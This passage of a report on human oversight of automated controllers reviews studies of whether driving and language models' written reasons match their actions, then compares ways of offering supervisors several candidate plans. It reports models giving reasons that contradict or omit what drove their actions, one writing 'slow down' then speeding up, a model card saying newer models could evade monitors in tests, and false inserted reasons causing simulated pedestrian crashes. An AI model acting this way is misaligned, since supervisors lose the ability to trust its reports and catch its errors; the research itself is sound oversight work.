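On average, the path was 39 cm shorter with the false car, 35 cm shorter with a false pedestrian, and 8 cm longer with an instruction to accelerate. These changes are small for a car that can cover up to 17 metres in that time, but they add up because the model plans repeatedly. When the researchers kept inserting the false car while the model drove, the car was 20 metres behind its normal position after about six seconds.

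So Alpamayo 1.5 responded to what its reason meant. In ORION, another driving model, the text affected the path but its meaning did not. The researchers took a text that ORION had written when it braked and inserted it at every step of a normal drive. The predicted path became shorter in 82% of steps, by 44 cm on average. When they shuffled the words into nonsense, the path became shorter in 81% of steps, by 43 cm. When they replaced the text with the word "depicts" repeated over and over, the path shortened by 85 cm. Without the nonsense texts, the researchers could easily have concluded that ORION was acting on its reasons.

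A supervisor who judged ORION and Alpamayo 1.5 by comparing their text with the car's movement would have trusted the wrong model. ORION's stated intentions agreed with its movement more often than Alpamayo's did. When a stopped car blocked the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, they agreed 92% of the time for ORION and 13% for Alpamayo, which had braked early and was already crawling while its text still called for braking. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that ORION's text and movement agreed because both responded to the same images, not because one caused the other. ORION also mentioned objects that were not there more often than Alpamayo did. In scenes with a pedestrian in the lane, it did so 50 to 72% of the time, depending on the distance, compared with 17 to 19% for Alpamayo.

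If the stated reason controls the car, a false reason can cause an accident. In a simulator, the researchers placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted a false statement that the road was clear into Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped when Alpamayo wrote its own reasons. With the pedestrian in the middle of the road, it crashed in three of four trials. The false reason had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. The simulator looked different from Alpamayo's training data, which probably made it rely more on the text than it would on a real road.

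### Paths that ignore the reason

Song and colleagues found much less influence. They trained an open vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on their 50,000 examples of real driving and tested it on 2,800 scenarios. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely the planned path matched a human driver's over three seconds.

| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Writes a reason, then a path | 92.6 |
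| Writes a reason, but researchers swap in a contradictory decision | 92.4 |
| Writes only a path | 92.6 |
| Writes only a path and gets no camera images | 92.9 |
| Writes a reason, but gets no speed, past movement or navigation goal | 54.6 |

The model without images scored as well as the others because a car's recent movement and destination are good predictors of where it will be three seconds later. This may partly be a weakness of the test, since a longer forecast or more sudden hazards might have made the images necessary.

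The researchers then changed the plan by mirroring the record of the car's past sideways movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The model reversed its planned manoeuvre, but its written reason still supported the original direction. The text contradicted the planned path in every example that the researchers inspected. A passenger who could see both would notice the contradiction, but one who saw only the text would read a sensible reason for turning left while the car prepared to turn right.

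*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1, an earlier version of the NVIDIA model, by disturbing its sensor input in eight ways across 1,996 driving clips. The model's path moved by 21.8 metres on average when its explanation changed, and by 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. A sudden change in the explanation may therefore be a useful warning, but this does not prove that the explanation steers the car, because a severe disturbance could change both separately. A supervisor who watches only the text would also get no warning when the path moves but the explanation stays the same.

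### Training the reason and the path to agree

Since nothing forces a model to follow its own text, developers have started to reward it for doing so. NVIDIA's team reported in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) that reinforcement learning improved the agreement between reasoning and action by 37%. Nguyen and colleagues note that NVIDIA's team did not publish how it measured this, but their own tests partly fit the claim. False reasons affected Alpamayo 1.5, which had this training, three to five times as much as the Alpamayo R1 model they tested, which they say had not. But Alpamayo 1.5 also had a stronger underlying model and more training data, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

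Foutter and colleagues found that rewarding good driving does not reliably improve the model's stated reasoning. When a person compared 200 pairs of outputs from an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning, the paths had often improved while the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse.

They then built a critic, a small model that checks five links: whether the scene description fits the images, the justification follows from the description, the decision follows from the justification, and the path carries out both the decision and the justification. They trained the critic on labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose Google model whose labels matched the majority of four human judges on 87 to 95% of examples, depending on the link. They used the critic's verdicts as a reward for a driving model trained on about 100,000 American scenes, and tested the driving model on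 about 20,000 German ones.

| What training rewarded | Outputs with all five links intact | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (starting point) | 27.7% | 6.1 m |
| Accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.2 m |
| Agreement with expert reasoning | 57.5% | 4.3 m |
| Accurate paths and the critic's approval | 61.4% | 4.3 m |

The critic helped and made the driving only slightly less accurate, but nearly four in ten outputs still had a broken link somewhere. Gemini was also the judge in this test, so the model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates well.

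In a harder test, the researchers edited hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming cars into 66 scenes. They counted how often a model both recognized the hazard in its reasoning and responded to it for that reason. The model trained with the critic did so in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes instead of three, which Foutter and colleagues describe as a 1.6-fold improvement. In one scene with a cyclist, a model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down and then sped up.

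They also say that passing all five checks doesn't establish faithfulness. A model could write a consistent account and still compute its path some other way, as ORION's agreement between text and movement shows.

### Written reasons in general-purpose models

Supervisors may increasingly read reasons from general-purpose language models, which developers have tested more widely. A common test is to give the model a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version, in which researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a different option from the model's first answer, chosen at random. If the model switches to the professor's option, the hint very probably influenced it, and the researchers can check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

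A 2025 Anthropic study, described in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention the hint they were given, and mentioned some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time. The 2026 paper also counted keywords in the output of open models and found that 87.5% of the working text acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A display that shows an officer only the final explanation may therefore leave out the most informative part.

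On a ship, an officer's earlier choice might play the same role as the professor. A controller built on a language model could propose a starboard turn because an officer approved one in the previous encounter, but give the collision regulations as its reason. The officer wouldn't know to look for a hint, because nobody on the bridge would know that the earlier approval had influenced the proposal.

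However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that searching for particular words can mislead. Mismatches between a model's stated conclusion and its action are also easy to miscount. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared the conclusions that language models wrote with the actions they then took. A program that searched the free text for the conclusion found a mismatch in 26.4% of one model's decisions. When the researchers had the model mark its decision with an explicit label, the rate fell to 0.7%. The program had often picked out an action that the model mentioned and then rejected. A supervisor skimming a paragraph of reasoning could easily make the same mistake, so a display should put the decision in a fixed place.

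Newer models can be harder to monitor. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the model card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, described a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Monitorability here means how far a model's written reasoning contains the information someone would need to catch its misbehaviour. In its safety overview, OpenAI wrote that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly tests in which researchers told the model to do so, but that it had seen no evidence of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text. The standard measures fell too, according to a passage from the system card quoted in the essay *Astra is hard to monitor*.

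These tests check for misbehaviour, whereas a supervisor usually wants to know why the controller chose a turn. Even so, an officer who has learned to rely on one model's written reasons cannot assume that a replacement model's reasons will reveal as much. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), researchers have also found that a model can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out something important.

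### Empty and misleading explanations

People may accept a reason simply because it has the form of a reason. In a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, someone asked to go first at a photocopier. When the person wanted to copy five pages, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if the person said they were in a rush, and 93% if the person said only that they had to make copies. With 20 pages, 24% agreed whether they heard no reason or that the person had to make copies, and 42% agreed when the person was in a rush.

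Letting a stranger go first is very different from approving a ship's turn, but the result for the larger request suggests that people read a reason more carefully when agreeing would inconvenience them more. An officer used to safe turns may approve the next one without reading the reason carefully, as people did with the five-page request. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea with a recommender system and found that explanations that revealed nothing about how it worked produced about as much reported trust as real ones.

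A misleading explanation can do more damage because it gives people something definite to believe. In a 2020 study, Lakkaraju and Bastani tested explanations of a bail model on people with legal training. The model used race and gender, but people were much more willing to trust it when the explanation left these out and cited acceptable factors related to them. Such an explanation can predict the model's decisions well, so checking its predictions would not reveal the omission. A driving model could mislead people in the same way if it plans from its past movement but its explanation cites the traffic.

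### Can an unfaithful explanation still help?

A supervisor doesn't always need to know why the controller chose a plan. If the displayed explanation is that there is a slow lorry ahead and a clear gap on the left, the supervisor can look for both. If they are there and the path goes left, the plan is probably reasonable. On this view, the explanation is a list of claims to check, and it hardly matters whether they were the controller's actual reasons.

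*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) has data that can test this reply. It uses 150 reasons and paths that Alpamayo 1.5 produced in reconstructions of real drives. Annotators judged whether each reason fitted the scene, proposed something safe and made sense. If a reason passed, they also judged whether the path did what it described. They judged separately whether each path was safe.

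| Result of the checks | Number | Unsafe paths |
|---|---|---|
| The reason was unsound | 50 | 8 |
| The reason was sound, but the path did something else | 26 | 7 |
| The reason was sound, and the path carried it out | 74 | 2 |

A supervisor who made both checks perfectly would have flagged 15 of the 17 unsafe plans, along with 61 safe ones. Picking 76 plans at random would have caught eight or nine of the unsafe ones. This gives the reply some support, whether or not the reasons caused the paths. The sample was deliberately varied, so the proportions on ordinary roads would be different.

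The reasons were least reliable for lane changes, when a supervisor might want them most. Only 16 of 42 reasons for changing lanes were sound, compared with 61 of 75 for keeping the lane. Of the 50 unsound reasons, 43 made a claim that the images did not support, such as describing a vehicle as "directly ahead" when it was in the next lane. A supervisor can catch such errors by looking, but has to do so every time.

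The annotators could take their time studying the video, while a supervisor in a car has only seconds. In the vehicle experiments, students could also check the facts in an explanation against a map, but they still did not catch more of the bad advice. The checks also miss anything the explanation leaves out. If an explanation is correct about a slow lorry but leaves out a cyclist beside the car, the supervisor may look for the lorry, see it and approve.

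Software could do some of the comparing. Yu and colleagues had language models judge whether each path matched its reason. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged four of the 74 matching pairs. The checker needed lane data. In one case, the reason was to move left around a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved right. Within its lane, the car had moved left. Without the lane data, the same model judged this a mismatch, and a supervisor looking at a path drawn without the lane could make the same error.

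## Is it better to offer several plans than one?

Even with a faithful explanation, a supervisor is still judging a single plan that the controller picked. Offering a candidate set, a small group of plans, lets the supervisor make part of the choice. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is the level where the computer narrows the options to a few and the person decides. It could help because the supervisor may know something the controller doesn't, or may notice a weakness in one plan by comparing it with another. But the set has to contain a sound plan, and the supervisor has to recognize it.

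### Keeping every option close to the best

The simplest way to build a set is to keep every option that scores nearly as well as the best one. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, did this for a game about fighting a forest fire. They used an AI agent that had learned by trial and error to score each possible action. Their program works like this:

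1. It rescales the agent's scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0.
2. It adds the same small random boost to every score except the best one.
3. It keeps the best action and every other action whose boosted score is within a chosen margin of the best.
4. The person picks one of the actions it kept.

An action a stays in the set if q(a) + W ≥ q(best) − ε, where q is the rescaled score, W is the boost and ε is the margin.

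Suppose the agent predicts that five possible actions will lose 20, 22, 28, 48 and 60 patches of forest, which gives rescaled scores of 1.0, 0.95, 0.8, 0.3 and 0. Ignoring the boost, the person gets two options with a margin of 0.1 and three with a margin of 0.25. A margin of 0 leaves only the agent's favourite, so the agent effectively decides, and a margin of 1 lets the person choose any of the five.

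The rule would also work with the ship planner's costs. In the crossing encounter from the section on producing explanations, the 40° turn had a cost of 28, the 20° turn 32 and keeping course 100. The rescaled scores are 1, 0.94 and 0, so with a margin of 0.1 the officer would see both turns. An officer who was happy to pass at 0.6 miles could pick the 20° turn.

In the head-on meeting, however, the starboard turn had a cost of 17, the port turn 56 and keeping course 100. The port turn's rescaled score is 0.53, so a margin of 0.1 leaves only the starboard turn. If the other ship swings across, contrary to the planner's forecast, the port turn is better, but the officer never sees it because the forecast makes the starboard turn look far better than it is.

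The rescaling also makes the number of good options shown depend on how bad the worst action is. If three actions would lose 20, 21 and 22 patches, their scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, and a margin of 0.25 leaves only the first, although the others are almost as good. If a fourth action would lose 60, the first three score 1, 0.975 and 0.95, and the person sees all three.

### Tuning the margin on people's results

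The best margin depends on how good the agent is and how well people choose, so Straitouri and colleagues find it by having people play at different margins. The random boost makes this search easier. Without it, an action with a score of 0.95 would suddenly enter the set when the margin reached 0.05. With the boost they used, it enters about 5% of the time at a margin of 0.03, 32% of the time at 0.04 and always at 0.05. They prove that, with the boost, people's average results change smoothly with the margin, so results at one margin are a rough guide to results at nearby margins.

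Their search first splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and has people play with the margin set to the middle of each half, 0.25 and 0.75. It discards any interval whose average result is so far below the best average that the interval is unlikely to contain the best margin. It then halves the remaining intervals and repeats the process with more games at each midpoint.

A margin tuned in this way should do at least as well on average as the person or the agent alone, since the choices include margins of 1 and 0, which correspond to those two cases. This holds only if later conditions resemble those during tuning. An officer who has grown tired or learned to pick the top item on the list might need a different margin. The program also uses the same margin in every situation, and the researchers expect that varying it could improve results.

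### The wildfire game

The researchers recruited 1,600 people online, and each played ten games. The map was a grid of 100 tiles, some of them on fire. On each turn, the player put out one burning tile, and the fire spread at random from the others to their healthy neighbours. A burning tile left alone burned out after three turns. Players could choose only tiles in the set, and the rest appeared faded. The score was the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

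At the best margin, about 0.1, people with the set did 29.65% better than people playing without it and 2.31% better than the agent alone. These percentages refer to a measure roughly equal to the number of tiles that caught fire. If people playing without the set lost 40 tiles, people with it would lose about 28 and the agent alone about 29. So nearly all of the improvement came from the agent's skill. People's choices still improved the agent's results slightly, which many combinations of a person and an AI system fail to do.

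The result does not show that people can refuse a bad plan, because players could not act outside the set. They were much worse than the agent when they played alone, so the set probably helped mainly by keeping them from bad moves. On a ship, the same restriction would prevent the officer from radioing the other vessel. Straitouri and colleagues describe the game as a toy and say that high-stakes uses would have to take safety into account. They tuned the margin for the best average performance, which does not rule out a few disasters.

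### Sets that usually contain a right answer

Straitouri and colleagues' rule does not say how often the set includes an acceptable action. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built sets that come with such a figure. Their robots take instructions in ordinary language, and a language model plans the next step. The method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a cut-off from examples with known answers:

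1. The researchers collect example situations, typically 400, and mark the right next step in each.
2. For every situation, the language model proposes four different next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
3. The program asks the model which option is right and records the probability that the model gives each one.
4. It finds the highest cut-off that the right option still clears in the required share of the examples.
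5. In a new situation, it keeps every option above that cut-off. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks a person to choose.

For a target of 85% with 400 examples, the right option's probability must reach the cut-off in 341 of them (401 × 0.85, rounded up). If the model gave the right option a probability of at least 0.2 in 341 examples, the cut-off is 0.2. Ren and colleagues set the cut-off slightly lower than this method gives, to be 99% confident that their particular 400 examples have not made it too strict.

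Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5, the metal bowl 0.3 and every other option less than 0.1, two options are above the cut-off, so the robot asks which one to use. Asking matters here because the metal bowl could start a fire.

The method works even when a model's probabilities are poor, because the cut-off is based on the model's record on the examples. A worse model gets a lower cut-off, which leads to larger sets and more questions for the person. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, tended to favour the last two options, whatever they were. In planning tests for a kitchen robot, its sets still met the 85% target, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of tasks, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM-2L.

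The robot's plans were right much more often when it could ask for help. In the kitchen, 87% were right, compared with 62% when it always followed the model's first choice. In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food to suit a person's tastes, which it only partly knew. Its plans were right in 76% of trials with help and 41% without, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

The 85% guarantee holds only under certain conditions, most of which the researchers list as limitations. New situations must be of the same kind as the examples. The text given to the model must describe all the relevant objects, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, although 87% of the plans were right. Most importantly for oversight, the guarantee assumes that the person always chooses correctly when a correct option is available,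 which is the ability that experiments with supervisors are trying to measure.

The guarantee also holds only on average. A robot could reach 85% by being right in 92% of ordinary situations, if these made up nine-tenths of the total, and in 22% of the rest. When the set of options leaves out the right answer but still contains several others, the robot asks and the supervisor can stop it. If only one wrong option remains, the robot carries it out without asking, so the supervisor never sees the cases in which the model is confidently wrong.

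### Making the options differ

A set of near-copies offers hardly any choice. Suppose the planner in the crossing encounter could propose turns of any size:

| Candidate | Cost |
|---|---|
| Turn 40° to starboard | 28 |
| Turn 43° to starboard | 28.5 |
| Turn 37° to starboard | 29 |
| Turn 20° to starboard | 32 |
| Slow to half speed | 45 |

The three lowest-cost candidates are almost the same turn. If the 40° turn leads over a shoal that the cost function leaves out, the other two probably do as well. To avoid this, a program can go down the list and skip any candidate that is too similar to one it has already chosen. If two turns must differ by at least 15°, it picks the 40° turn, the 20° turn and the lower speed. These options are more varied, but the third is worse, with a cost of 45 instead of 29.

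Researchers in automated planning use the term diverse planning for finding several different plans made up of separate actions. A common way to measure the difference between two plans is to divide the number of actions that appear in only one of them by the total number of different actions in the two plans. Two warehouse plans with ten actions each, eight of them in common, contain twelve different actions. Four of those appear in only one plan, so the difference is a third. A program might look for plans that differ by at least a half.

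Other methods rely on categories that mean something to the person. Ren and colleagues gave their language model examples to encourage it to propose steps with different meanings rather than the same step in different words. A flight-planning program could find the best route north of a storm and the best one south of it. Constraints like those Krarup and colleagues used to answer people's questions would also work, such as a requirement that the plan not slow the ship down. The categories have to suit the task, though, and one of the deck officers saw no need for slower alternatives.

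Even very different plans can share a mistake. In the head-on meeting, a starboard turn and a lower speed would look quite different on the chart, but both could be wrong if the planner assumed that the other ship would hold its course. A more useful set might contain the starboard turn, which is best if the other ship holds its course, and the port turn, which is best if it swings across. The officer would see that the decision depends on what the other ship does, and could watch it or call it. This only works if the designers have thought of the assumption that turns out to be false.

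### Pilots and a poor route

People in the fire game chose among options that were nearly all reasonable by the agent's standards. An older experiment with professionals shows what can happen when a computer's suggestion is bad. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around storms. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying behind them. All of them had weather maps, forecasts, and estimates of fuel and arrival time for each route. The researchers divided them into three groups of ten:

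- Pilots in the sketching group drew their own routes on the map, and the computer filled in details such as fuel use and altitude.
- Pilots in the request group could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
- Pilots in the automatic group had both tools, and the computer suggested a route as soon as it found a problem with the original one.

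Each pilot worked through the same four cases. The third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was designed to make the computer suggest a poor route by default. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could grow and merge. A western route was clearly better.

| Third case | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
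| Took the poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Worked out more than one kind of route in detail | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The first row is weak evidence by itself because it covers so few pilots. If the tools had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between one and four pilots about 30% of the time.

The second row is more surprising, because the pilots in the automatic group were the most likely to work out alternatives. Several of them drew a western route or had the computer find one, then rejected it only because of moderate turbulence towards the end. They accepted the computer's suggestion instead, without asking what would happen if the storms moved. One of these pilots said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore thought that "overreliance" was too shallow a label. The pilots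 did compare routes, but they held the alternative to a standard they never applied to the suggestion.

The sketching pilots considered the uncertainty more because they drew the route leg by leg. In the first case, this made them zoom in on the point where the computer's route turned close to the storm. Six of the ten chose a route that stayed further away, while 18 of the 20 pilots in the other groups accepted the computer's route. Both choices were reasonable.

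Drawing a route also had drawbacks. In the second case, four of the sketching pilots flew south of a storm into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. At most one of the other 20 pilots made that mistake. Three of the sketching pilots had never looked at the wind map. In the third case, one sketching pilot went all the way round the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than he would have on the sensible western route.

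These results are about a single suggestion. Layton and colleagues proposed offering several candidate routes as a remedy. The computer would show the best route of each kind, such as one north of the storm and one south of it, and having to choose might make pilots look at the weather more closely. They didn't test this, and they warned that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one, or fail to notice that the routes were poor.

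Their fourth case gives a different reason to offer several plans. A storm near Dallas was slowly moving north-east. A route north of it was slightly shorter, while a southern one took three minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel but was safer if the storm grew. Ten of the 30 pilots chose the southern route, most of the others went north, and the researchers said there was no objective way to decide who was right. Offering both routes lets the pilot decide whether the extra safety is worth the time and fuel, instead of leaving that choice to the controller.

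### When the person and the computer both propose options

One compromise is for the computer to propose some options and the person to add others. In an experiment by Endsley and Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a simulated control task under many divisions of labour. These differed in whether the person, the computer or both monitored the displays, generated options, selected one and carried it out.

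People performed significantly worse when they and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. One possible reason is that they spent time switching between their own ideas and the computer's. The result suggests that an extra source of options doesn't always help.

The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that choosing an action keeps people informed. When the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and greater awareness of the situation, and performance improved slightly. In the pooled experiments described in the first section, by contrast, awareness tended to fall as automation rose. Making a choice may take attention away from the situation when options change quickly. If so, offering several plans could distract supervisors in heavy traffic, even if it helped when they had more time.

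### Choosing a path for a remote car

Remote operators who help automated cars, such as robotaxis, often have to decide how a stuck car should get past an obstacle. In early systems, the operator marked a path on the screen for the car to follow. This avoided steering over a delayed connection, but the car tended to stop and start.

*Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (2023) describes a system that proposes paths itself when an automated car gets stuck. The car is designed to drive only under certain conditions and within certain rules. The system looks for ways to relax those rules and offers a remote operator several paths, each labelled with the rule it would change. If a van were blocking the lane, for example, one path might cross a solid line and another might use the hard shoulder. The operator judges only whether the change is acceptable,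 while the car remains responsible for driving and for safety along the path.

This division of labour is sensible because the operator can judge how the options differ. Someone looking at camera images can tell whether it's reasonable to cross a line on an empty street, but can't easily check the car's braking distance. The system was a proof of concept demonstrated in simulation, so it is not evidence that operators spot unsafe paths. If the car had failed to detect a cyclist, every path on offer could be dangerous, and the label about the solid line would draw the operator's attention away from the cyclist.

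Two other projects provide some evidence about what operators want. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and Andersson, 2025), 23 people handled requests from automated cars at road works, with up to four requests at once. They clearly preferred path planning to guiding the cars by trajectory or waypoints. *Trajectory Guidance* (2024) describes a system that leaves the operator in charge of the route but stabilizes the car automatically. The paper suggests that help with planning the path could make operators faster, but the system had been shown only at a live event, and the paper calls for a proper user study. A preference for an interface, like a high rating for an explanation, doesn't show that operators refuse unsafe paths.

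### Switching from a good plan to a bad one

If a supervisor sees only one plan and it is sound, the only mistake they can make is to reject it. If they see several plans, they can also choose an unsound plan over the sound one. This could cancel the benefit of having a choice, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose the controller's top-ranked plan is wrong in 50 of 1,000 encounters. An officer who sees only that plan refuses 60% of the wrong ones, so 20 get through. Now suppose the officer sees three plans. In 30 of the 50 encounters, one of the other plans is sound, and the officer chooses a sound plan in 24 of them and a wrong one in six. In the other 20, all three plans are wrong, but having a choice makes the officer assume that one must be right. The officer refuses all three in only eight of these encounters, so 12 more wrong plans get through. The total is 18, compared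 with 20 when the officer sees one plan.

In the 950 encounters where the favourite is sound, suppose that 200 sets also contain an unsound alternative, and the officer picks it 5% of the time. That adds ten wrong plans:

| Wrong plans carried out | One plan | Three plans |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite was wrong (50 encounters) | 20 | 18 |
| Favourite was sound (950 encounters) | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 28 |

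With different numbers, offering several plans would be better than offering one. In the wildfire game, people's changes to the agent's preferred plan did slightly more good than harm overall. But an experiment testing whether several plans improve oversight has to include cases in which every plan is wrong, let people reject them all, and count how often people switch from a sound plan to an unsound one. The wildfire game did not let people reject every plan. The pilots could reject the computer's route, but that route was bad only in the third case.

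### What the list leaves out

By choosing which plans to offer, designers influence which actions the supervisor considers. If every option is a change of course or speed, a ship's officer is less likely to think of radioing the other ship. The supervisor also judges each plan against the others on the list, so a mediocre turn looks better alongside two bad ones than alongside a good one.

The most direct remedy is to allow an answer outside the list. In the system that Ren and colleagues built, the option "not listed here" lets the person supply the right step. However, this option must clear the same cut-off as the others, so the robot offers it only when the model estimates that its list is fairly likely to be incomplete. A permanent "none of these" button would serve a supervisor better. The pilots' planning tool went further by always letting them draw their own route. Layton and colleagues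 recommended keeping that freedom because pilots reasonably have different preferences.

Endsley and Kaber's result suggests that this freedom could make decisions worse, at least when people have to generate options at the same time as the computer. A designer could try to avoid this by letting the officer name an alternative only after rejecting the list. That would separate the two activities, but take longer.

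### The time it takes to compare

Decision aids in general can make decisions take longer, often without the hoped-for gain in accuracy. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a report from the office of the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist, lists this among their known problems, drawing on about four decades of research and experience with automation.

This is worse when the vehicle is moving. The ship's planner starts again every five seconds. If an officer needs ten seconds to judge a plan, judging three takes half a minute. Meanwhile the planner will run six more times, so the list could change before the officer has finished. Simulating ahead, as Jose and colleagues did, would give the officer more time, but forecasts made further ahead are less reliable.

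Whether offering several plans slows people down also depends on what they would otherwise do. Looking at three plans takes longer than approving one, but probably less time than drawing a path from scratch. So several plans look more attractive for a remote operator helping a stationary car than for an officer whose ship is closing on another.

Designers can save supervisors' time by having the controller ask for help only when it is unsure. The sets of candidate plans that Ren and colleagues built reduced the need for human help by 10 to 24% compared with simpler ways of deciding when to ask. The saving comes from cases where the model is confident and doesn't ask, so supervisors would need another safeguard against its confident mistakes.

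### Evidence for and against each option

Offering several plans can also amount to offering one if the display recommends one of them. Students in the vehicle experiments always had two vehicles to choose from, but once the aid recommended one, they only had to agree or disagree. The map in the wildfire game showed which tiles were available without recommending one. However, leaving out the recommendation may deprive the supervisor of the most useful information the controller can provide. Recommendations helped the students in the study by Gegoff and colleagues choose the right vehicle.

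In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed replacing recommendations with what he called evaluative AI. He argued that a recommendation puts people in the position of accepting or rejecting someone else's conclusion, whereas people normally reach decisions by considering several possibilities and looking for evidence about each. On his proposal, the person decides which options to examine, and the system gives evidence for and against each one. For the crossing encounter, the display might look like this:

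| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 40° to starboard | Passes at 0.9 miles; follows the rules | Twice the departure cost of the 20° turn |
| Turn 20° to starboard | Passes at 0.6 miles; follows the rules; smaller detour | Less room if the other vessel speeds up |
| Keep course | No detour | Passes at 0.1 miles; breaks the rules |

This would correct the one-sidedness of the ship's explanations, which left out every cost on which the chosen plan was worse. It would also solve the problem in the pilots' third case. Pilots who rejected the western route because of turbulence would have seen, in the same place, that the eastern route ran between two storms that might merge.

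Miller based his proposal on research into how people make decisions, not on a trial with supervisors. The experiment by Gegoff and colleagues gives the proposal little support, because information without a recommendation did not improve students' choices. But that experiment did not test giving evidence for and against each option, as Miller proposes, so his version might do better, though it would take longer to read than a recommendation.

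The evidence would still come from the controller's own model. If the computer treats a forecast as certain, as it did for the pilots, it won't list the uncertainty as a point against the eastern route. In the head-on meeting, the display would show the ship passing at a safe distance after the starboard turn, and the officer could catch the mistake only if the evidence included the assumption that the other ship would hold its course.

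## Do the gains hold for trained operators and across studies?

Most of the experiments on explanations tested students with little practice. Professionals might gain less from a transparent display, because an experienced navigator may spot a bad plan without one. They might also gain more, because they can use information that would mean little to a student. Many also work under rules about what they must check.

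Researchers have tested transparent automation on professionals in four main settings:

| Setting | Participants | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear control rooms | Licensed operating crews | Crew performance |
| Collision avoidance at sea | 34 navigators | Situation awareness, workload, task performance |
| Airliners that need a new destination | 12 airline pilots | Trust, checking, agreement |
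| Air traffic control | 34 controllers | Acceptance, agreement, understanding, workload |

The researchers planted no wrong advice in the pilot and controller studies, so those two cannot show whether a display helps professionals refuse it.

### Nuclear control rooms

Much of the automation in a nuclear plant works without a command from the crew. For instance, an interlock may keep a pump from starting until a valve is open. If an operator tries to start the pump and nothing happens, the pump's display doesn't show whether the pump is broken or the interlock is blocking it.

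Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room of an entire plant. In two of them, displays showed the interlocks, controllers, protection systems and automatic programs that act on individual parts of the plant, and crews appeared to perform better as a result. In the other, the automation took control of the plant and carried out operating procedures itself while separate displays showed what it was doing, and the benefit did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson summarize the results as human performance in general, without a separate figure for faulty automatic actions that crews caught.

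One possible reason is the amount a crew has to follow. The operator whose pump won't respond needs to know only that the interlock is on. When the automation is working through the procedure for a leaking pipe, the crew has to know which step it has reached, which readings determined the branch it took, and what it will do next. Then they have to compare all this with the state of the plant.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, warn that showing operators everything about advanced automation will almost certainly overload them. They cite a 2009 experiment in a Norwegian control-room simulator in which extra information distracted operators from their main tasks.

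The pooled analysis of degree of automation suggests another reason, since people seemed to lose most when the computer took over choosing the action. Procedure automation chooses actions, while an interlock only blocks some of them. But Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) doubted that analysis and tested its predictions with licensed crews. The procedure automation also had its own screens, so the three experiments cannot show whether the type of automation or the separate screens made the difference.

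Hiding simple automation can be disastrous. Skraaning and colleagues discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a function that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing left this function out of the pilots' manual and their transition training. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor triggered it, and the pilots had no way to tell from the cockpit what it was doing. But Skraaning and colleagues also point out that electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year. They leave open the question of when to show automation and when to hide it.

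Researchers have also planted errors in computerized nuclear procedures, which comes closer to testing oversight. A green tick beside a step on the screen meant that the plant met the required condition. The researchers left out some correct ticks and added some false ones. At a training centre, operators without licences noticed the missing ticks but not the false ones. A false tick is the more dangerous error, because the crew may move on before the plant meets the condition.

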